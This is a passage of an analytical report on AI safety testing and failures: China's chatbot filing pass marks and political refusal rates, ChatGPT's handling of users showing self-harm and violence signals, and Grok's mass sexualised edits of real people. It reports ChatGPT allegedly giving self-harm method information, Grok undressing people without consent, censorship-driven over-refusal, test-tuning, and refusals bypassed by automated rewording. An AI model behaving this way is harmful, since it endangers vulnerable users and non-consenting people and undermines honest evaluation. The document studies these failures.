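where *N* is the number of answers, *s* the share of everyday questions that resemble the test questions and *q* the pass rate. This assumes that all other questions get clean answers. If *s* is 1%, the chatbot gives 1,000 bad answers a day, or 365,000 a year. If *s* is 8%, it gives 8,000 a day.

Users might see fewer bad answers than that, because the 90% mark applies to the model's text before any other processing. In the 1% case, an output filter that caught nine in ten bad answers would leave 100 a day. But neither document sets a pass mark for such a filter.

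If the chatbot refused 5% of the 990,000 ordinary questions, the most the test allows, it would turn away 49,500 a day. The true figure would probably be far lower, because the test questions it must answer were chosen to be close to forbidden subjects.

### What the pass marks can hide

An inspector can repeat these tests and get a number, which is impossible with OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. The tests also measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the tests for harmful answers and forbidden questions, but it would fail the last test with a refusal rate of 100%. A crude filter that blocked every mention of the Communist Party would probably fail it too.

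The main weakness is that the 90% mark is an average over very different harms. An insulting remark about people from one province counts the same as advice that could get someone killed. The minimum question counts make this worse, because the general bank needs 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk but only 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the seven risks to other people's rights, which include endangering someone's health, may take up only 140. A chatbot could fail all 140, answer every other question acceptably and score about 93%. The refusal test might not reveal the problem either, because its questions need to cover only the political and discrimination groups. By contrast, a chatbot that failed every question in the political group would score at most about 80% and fail.

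Chance also affects whether a chatbot passes. A chatbot whose true pass rate is 89% has about a one in six chance of reaching 90% on a single sample of 1,000. One whose true refusal rate for forbidden requests is 93% has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on 300 questions. Neither document limits how often a company may draw a new sample.

Under the 2024 procedure, the company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. The company also writes the question banks. It should update them every month, but the documents don't say how many questions must change, so the company can keep most of a bank the same and tune its model to it. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping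 AI companies*, agencies now prepare chatbots for the test much as tutors prepare students for an exam.

The regulator seems to have asked for more than the written minimum. In July 2024 the same newspaper, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials also questioned the models directly, including about President Xi Jinping. Larger question banks and outside questioners make it harder to pass by memorising answers, but they do not change which harms the test emphasises.

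None of the pass marks measures resistance to jailbreaks. Under the 2025 standard, companies are supposed to monitor for adversarial attacks, but a company can pass without showing that its model still refuses when a determined user tries to bypass its safeguards.

### How Chinese models behave

Researchers outside the filing process have mostly studied how models answer political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They tested some of the models in 2023 and the others in 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese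 models were not simply more cautious or less capable.

The models differed in accuracy as well as in how often they refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology, and a test that counts refusals would record this as an answer.

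Newer models are fairly selective about which political requests they refuse. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China and 24% when they concerned a foreign democracy. The models refused 60% of requests to organise other people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They also refused 54% of requests to organise support *for* the government.

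These rates are far above the 5% limit, but they don't show that the models would fail the official test. The limit applies to a question bank the company writes, and the company doesn't have to include a request for help with a petition. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a company could count a deflection, such as sending the user to official channels, as an answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and the foreign democracy shrank by about 42 percentage points, to roughly 20. But 23% of the Chinese answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English.

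The same study used a separate set of requests about authoritarian politics to test how easily refusals could be circumvented. When the Chinese models refused a request in English, an automated search for other wordings got them to help in 74.5% of cases, though this result is preliminary. Across all the models in the study, the refusal rate barely predicted how hard the refusals were to get around, which is a serious problem for a standard that measures only the refusal rate.

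Filters outside the model do some of the blocking. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's programming interface sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found the same error in a test unrelated to politics. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company, because its annual report quoted a speech by Xi. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's interface but answered all of them through a third-party service. A score therefore applies to one way of accessing a model, which may behave differently when accessed another way.

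Such false alarms were rare. The eight models from Chinese providers refused to answer financial questions in 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. On a broader set of social issues, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reported refusal rates for DeepSeek of 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom of speech in China. A model could stay within an overall limit of 5% while refusing nearly every question on a few subjects.

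It is hard to say how much of this behaviour the rules cause. Pan and Xu point out that the tested version of ChatGLM, which predates the 2023 regulation behind the filing system, refused much less than the later Chinese models, but this is only one model. Training data probably contributes too. American models also refused 23% of Liu and colleagues' requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when researchers used Chinese instead of English.

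### Enforcement in 2026

Filing is now routine, with 1,245 services filed by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. A year earlier, the totals were 611 and 306, according to CEIAS. Each product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. The notice does not include test scores or the number of rejected submissions, so outsiders cannot tell how often a service fails.

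After a service launches, the regulator relies on campaigns and penalties. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted AI-made false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. The makers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and outputs. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these totals without knowing how much bad content remained.

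Two weeks later the regulator published a set of penalty cases. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) highlights those about labelling AI-generated content and about intermediaries that provide access to large models. These intermediaries matter for filtering because, as the Kimi result shows, using a different route to a model can bypass its developer's filter.

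It is unclear how closely companies follow the numerical standard between filings. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, doubts that all companies rushing to release new models will follow it. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after every important update, but a developer that releases models every few months must decide for itself which updates are important.

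## ChatGPT and users at risk: what happens after a filter detects danger

Companies outside China also decide for themselves what to do when a filter detects something worrying. Two incidents involving ChatGPT have led to a public dispute over those decisions. A 16-year-old user in California killed himself in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Canadian whose account OpenAI had banned killed eight people. In both cases, OpenAI's systems reportedly detected signs of danger months earlier.

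### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death on 11 April 2025. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

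The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company already blocked requests for song lyrics and other copyrighted text. ChatGPT often suggested that Adam seek help and then continued the conversation. The family says it also gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. His parents learned of the conversations only when they searched his devices after he died.

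These are one side's allegations. The complaint attributes at least some of the scores to the Moderation API, OpenAI's free filter, which any developer can run on a transcript. A high score therefore doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI saw an alert while Adam was alive.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and about people who had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and objected to its argument that Adam had violated the terms of use. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court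 the transcripts under seal.

Both sides' counts could be correct. A hundred referrals to a helpline show that ChatGPT repeatedly recognised the danger, but also suggest that referrals were not enough. It is much harder to establish whether another response would have saved him.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family sued, describes the company's safeguards at the time. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and its classifiers were supposed to block answers that broke this training. If the family's account is accurate, both layers failed. OpenAI acknowledged that content sometimes got through because the classifier underestimated its severity. The post also describes a team of human reviewers for users who planned to harm others, but no equivalent for users who might harm themselves. To respect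 users' privacy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, DW reports. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

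In June 2025, months before the attack, OpenAI banned the B.C. shooting suspect's ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the flagged conversations as violent scenarios and reports that employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed to the press that staff had considered a referral.

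A strict threshold protects people who write violent fiction or vent their anger, but it can depend on details that someone planning an attack has little reason to type. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible by the time of the letter because, O'Leary explains, a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI says that if it discovered the same account today, it would refer the account to the police. In the letter, OpenAI does not promise to re-examine other accounts it banned under the old criteria.

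The ban had a limited effect. After the authorities released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning violators had missed. It gave that account to the police. The company promised to improve this system, periodically review the thresholds of its automated detectors and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

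Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have received a report of disturbing conversations eight months before the shooting, and their options would have depended on the content of those conversations and what they already knew about her. The case is also easier to judge now than in June 2025, when the reviewers had to distinguish this account from others with violent content whose owners never hurt anyone.

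### Why scoring single messages is not enough

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to find a new home for a dog. The question is harmless on its own, but it may be a warning sign of suicide if the person wrote that they couldn't go on, whether an hour earlier or last week in a different conversation. A filter that scores each message separately will treat the question the same way in every case.

Simple probability shows how much information such a filter discards. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Over 1 Million People a Week Discuss Suicide With ChatGPT*. Take that as the starting chance that a user is at risk, and suppose that a certain kind of ambiguous remark is three times as common among people at risk as among others. If the remarks are independent pieces of evidence, then after *n* of them

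odds that the user is at risk = starting odds × 3ⁿ.

One remark raises the chance from 0.15% to 0.45%, and six raise it to about 52%. A filter that scored each remark separately and needed a 50% chance to flag one would flag none of them.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a novelist working on a chapter about suicide may send dozens of worrying messages in an evening, all for the same innocent reason. A system therefore also has to consider the purpose of the messages.

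Photographs can be just as hard to judge without context. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the last image Adam Raine sent, which showed his preparations, received a self-harm score of 0%. By then the conversations contained months of explicit warnings.

ChatGPT's responses can also become less safe as a conversation grows. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. People in distress may be especially vulnerable to this because they can talk for hours. Adam's family says he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

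Single-prompt tests, which have one question and one answer, cannot detect this problem. The complaint cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which includes results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The family argues that OpenAI relied almost entirely on single prompts when it evaluated GPT-4o. The longer tests may also have included harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the perfect score on single prompts was a poor guide to how the model would behave in longer conversations.

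### What OpenAI added

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Anthropic's fallback does almost the opposite, sending a flagged request to a less capable model. A user in crisis needs a more careful answer, and a weaker model could make things worse.

OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month. Parents can limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system determines that a teenager may be in distress. Unlike a helpline number alone, an alert brings in someone who can act outside the chat. But it helps only if a parent uses the controls, and it could make matters worse for a teenager whose distress comes from home. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the company would soon let adults choose a trusted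 contact to receive similar notifications.

Age prediction is meant to extend protection to teenagers who have not told ChatGPT their age. When a user is known or predicted to be under 18, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and self-harm. OpenAI also trained it not to take part in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. A wrong prediction either applies these restrictions to an adult or fails to apply them to a teenager. Adam Raine's family says ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16, so prediction wouldn't have been necessary in his case.

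OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety context, a method for handling risk that builds across conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. If a note becomes relevant in a later conversation, ChatGPT can use it, for example by declining to give details it would normally provide. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though the company may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

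### Measured effects

OpenAI has published results for several of these changes. All of them come from its own tests.

| Change | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | Answers in conversations about suicide | About 91% behaved as intended, up from 77% |
| Context updates, May 2026 | Long single conversations | Safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others |
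| Context updates, May 2026 | Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations in which signs of self-harm or violence are implicit | Significant gains on every test set |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Six categories of risk to users under 18 | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in all six |

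The percentages for May 2026 are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting points. If the percentages are relative gains, a rise in safe responses from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both count as a 50% improvement. The first would leave 70% of the responses unsafe and the second 10%.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra are closer to real use than single-prompt tests are. In the self-harm and violence tests, typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also ran these conversations with safety context. For users under 18, the largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, with smaller gains on self-harm, sexual content, emotional reliance and gore. OpenAI chose difficult cases, some adversarial, so the scores do not estimate how often the model fails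 in ordinary use.

OpenAI ran the under-18 tests with the teenage protections already switched on, so they measure how the model treats users already identified as minors, not how reliably the system identifies them. If age prediction recognised 80% of teenagers and the model then behaved correctly 95% of the time, only 76% of teenagers would get the intended treatment, although the test score would be 95%. The unrecognised 20% would depend on the protections for adults.

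The published tests also grade only what the model writes. They don't measure how many people called a helpline, whether a parent read an alert in time or whether a reviewer made the right decision. If someone had graded ChatGPT's referrals to Adam Raine one at a time, many might have passed.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries have little downside for most people. The downside may be greater for counsellors and crime writers, whose work regularly produces worrying summaries.

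### Earlier intervention, privacy and false alarms

A refusal or a ban can stop someone who asks for help with malware, but a suicidal user remains in danger after the chat ends and may have lost the only place where they were talking about suicide. This is the main difficulty with the family's argument that ChatGPT should have ended Adam's conversations as readily as it refuses to reproduce a book. Abruptly cutting off a person in crisis could do far more harm than wrongly refusing to print a song lyric.

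ChatGPT can refuse to give dangerous information and still hold a supportive conversation. The complaint says OpenAI's guidelines required a refusal on self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to "take extra care." The family says the company made this change to keep users engaged. But OpenAI's policy forbade ChatGPT from giving instructions for self-harm, so the allegation that it gave them anyway is more damaging than the allegation that it kept talking.

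Bringing in another person is a bigger step. The argument for it is that some people will not seek help however often a chatbot suggests it, and a parent, doctor or police officer can do things a chatbot can't. OpenAI cites the private nature of ChatGPT conversations as a reason against it. People who fear that a frank message could lead to a police visit may stop writing frankly, and the system would then lose the signs of danger it relies on. A police visit can also frighten or endanger someone already in crisis.

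The number of users makes all of this harder. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate, applied to 800 million weekly users, gives 1.2 million people a week. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would produce about 1.9 million alarms a week, of which 57% would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, OpenAI would need about 7,800 full-time reviewers. Even most of the correct alarms would concern people who are not about to harm themselves, since suicidal thoughts are much more common than acting on them.

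Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that says its filter detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But a filter that never flagged anyone would classify 99.85% of weekly users correctly, based on OpenAI's estimate.

Mass violence is far rarer, so the base-rate problem is much worse. If 80 of the 800 million users were planning an attack, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the others would flag 72 people planning attacks and about 80,000 who were not.

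How sure a company should be depends on what it plans to do. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *b* the benefit of acting when it is and *h* the harm of acting when it isn't, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*).

Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm. If that harm is a hundredth of the good the number does for someone in danger, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify showing it. If an unnecessary police visit did a quarter as much harm as a necessary one did good, the police should come only when the chance of danger was above 20%. The threshold is lower for a possible mass shooting because preventing one would do enormous good, but 80,000 alarms would still need to be narrowed down.

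This reasoning supports responding in steps, with less intrusive measures at low levels of suspicion and intrusive ones only after a person has reviewed the case. It also suggests that OpenAI's system had a gap in 2025. If the family's counts are right, a rule that sent an account to a human reviewer only after ten messages had scored above 90% would still have flagged Adam Raine's. The reviewer would not have had to call the police. But OpenAI's published procedure in August 2025 did not include human review for users who were a danger only to themselves.

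### The lawsuits

Courts have not yet settled the dispute over Adam Raine's death. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists his family's case in a California proceeding that brings together claims against OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT. By December 2026, the proceeding included 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

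In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, by his father's account, he and ChatGPT used the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. A self-harm filter is unlikely to flag philosophical terms, so the alleged pattern is another example of context that a single message may not reveal. The case also tests more recent safeguards, since OpenAI had by then introduced parental controls and updated its models' responses to distress, though it did not publicly describe its safety summaries until three weeks after the death.

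A central legal question in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families say it is a product and that design choices, such as encouraging emotional intimacy, are defects. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families could not rely on the stricter rules of product liability, under which a defective design can be enough to make a company liable. They would still have their negligence claims, but would need to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

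State governments have focused instead on what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main claim is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and doing too little to check users' ages. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

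These claims make OpenAI's published descriptions of its safeguards important evidence. A company's argument that no filter catches everything is weaker if it told parents otherwise in its marketing. The suits are now before courts in nine states, which may draw different conclusions from many of the same facts.

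## Grok's sexualised images of real people, January 2026

Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images on request and posted them in public. This failure was more basic than those alleged in the ChatGPT cases, where OpenAI's systems reportedly detected danger and the dispute is about what the company did next. The largest AI companies had typically set strict limits on edits like Grok's, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

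### From the edit button to the first restrictions

xAI also owned X, the social network on which Grok has a public account. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users change any posted picture by typing what they wanted. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that the feature was on by default, with no way to opt out. Users could also ask the Grok account for an edit in a public reply. A harasser could therefore make the altered picture appear in the victim's own replies, as Lawfare describes.

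Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

X first responded officially on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X threatened to suspend users who prompted Grok to make illegal content but announced no change to Grok itself. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026), however, reports that the Grok account posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot runs that account, so the post is weak evidence of what the company knew or was doing.

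On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

### Estimating the number of images

The nonprofits AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each analysed a sample of Grok's public images, as did reporters at the *New York Times*.

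| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share to all 4.4 million images, which gave an estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH estimated that about 3 million of 4.6 million images were sexualised. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images.

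Because CCDH's sample was random, the likely sampling error can be calculated. It is about 30,000 either way for the 3 million figure, and the range for the images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors of judgement could be larger, since a model or a person has to classify images by how old someone looks and whether the content is sexual. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexual.

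None of these figures measures how many people were undressed against their will. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine consent. Some of the images may show people who edited their own pictures, as Musk apparently did. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes non-sexual images.

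### Which layer failed

xAI did have a written policy. It prohibited pornography that used real people's likenesses and any sexual content involving minors, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). But a picture of a woman in a bikini is not clearly pornography, so many of the edits may have fallen into a gap that X addressed only on 14 January. Grok's published safety rules also told it to assume that users had good intentions, as *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reports. That can be a sensible way to treat an ambiguous question, but a user's good intentions are no substitute for the consent of the person in the photograph.

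Grok's check on requests was weak long before the edit button appeared. A person who worked on its image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress someone were common from spring 2025 and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's estimate, but the millions of images that followed are consistent with it.

Less is known about the check on finished images. X typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, according to one of the *Post*'s sources. This method misses newly edited images because they are not in any database. Classifiers that analyse what an image shows don't have that problem, and they were easy to obtain. The article by Conger and colleagues links to OpenAI's free moderation filter, which scores images for sexual content, though not for sexual content involving minors.

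Most of a filter's alarms would also have been correct. If 41% of all Grok's images were sexualised, a mediocre classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would be right in about 93% of its alarms. False alarms are a much smaller problem here than in a search for rare requests, such as those for help with a weapon. An image classifier can't tell whether the person consented, but a company can refuse all sexualised edits of real people. This would affect few legitimate users, since few people need edited images of themselves in a swimsuit.

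The claim that xAI ran no such classifier is only an inference. The company may have run one with the threshold set too high. Georges, an expert whose company AetherLab wants to sell this kind of testing, recommended checking both requests and outputs but said he did not know how xAI's checks worked.

The slow response is better documented. Two people told the *Post* that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at rivals. Once the surge began, X took eight days to impose its first limit and two weeks to announce a ban on the edits themselves. At the rate Conger and colleagues estimated, Grok made about 200,000 more sexualised images of women with each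 day of delay.

X was also slow to remove the images. Many victims said X did not answer their reports, according to Fortune (2026). On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, Holyrood reports.

Ordinary users got these images by asking for them, and the company took two weeks to act. That doesn't fit Musk's explanation that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes has unexpected results, which the company fixes immediately. Musk also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His denial is narrower than CCDH's finding, which includes children in underwear or swimwear, so both could be true of the images on X. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according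 to Indicator.

Better resistance to jailbreaks would have made little difference, because users didn't need a jailbreak to get sexualised edits. To prevent those edits, xAI first needed to apply a kind of filter that its competitors already used. Researchers have since tested how well Grok 4.5's text safeguards hold up against determined attackers, which is a separate issue.

### Payment as a safeguard

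Conger and colleagues found that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. Payment can also discourage misuse by linking an account to a bank card and making it more expensive to return after a ban.

But the restriction left large gaps. The Verge's *The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reports that it applied only to images requested by tagging Grok in a post. Any X user could still use Grok's editing tools. Futurism notes that subscribers could also still undress people in images.

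A paywall reduces the number of attempts, but not the share that succeed or the harm each success causes. It also isn't a form of trusted access, because paying for a subscription doesn't give anyone a good reason to create an image of a stranger undressed. Critics accused the company of making money from abuse. The paywall made some sense as an emergency measure while engineers built a filter, but it was not an adequate safeguard by itself.

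### What later checks found

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10% by 13–14 January. Most of the fall must have preceded X's announcement on the evening of 14 January, so X may already have changed its filters. A paywall alone would not necessarily have lowered the share, although paying users may have requested different images. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

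The new block covered Grok's public account, but its website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, according to AI Forensics. On 19 January, AI Forensics researchers were still finding images of people they suspected were minors, which they reported to French regulators. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which a reporter from The Verge used Grok to alter photographs of himself for free through the app, the chatbot on X and the website, which didn't require an account.

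Nine Reuters reporters ran a larger test with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, although the reporters had told it that the subjects did not consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly identical requests and refused them all. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not show whether Grok would have refused those.

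The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that the share of requests Grok fulfilled in the Reuters test fell from 82% to 67%, but that Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed anything. With so few attempts, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the underlying rate had not changed. Only seven of the 24 failed attempts led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In others, Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or showed a different person, so some of the failures may not have been deliberate refusals.

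xAI answered Reuters' detailed questions with the message "Legacy Media Lies". X had said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Months later, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own site. xAI removed the ones WIRED had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

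### The official inquiries

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material are among the kinds of illegal content the Act prioritises. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the site.

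The investigation is still open. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside those on protecting children from pornography. It had made no provisional finding by then and promised another update before the end of the year. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with one another, provide search, or produce pornography, so the British rules apply more clearly to Grok's public posts than to images people make privately.

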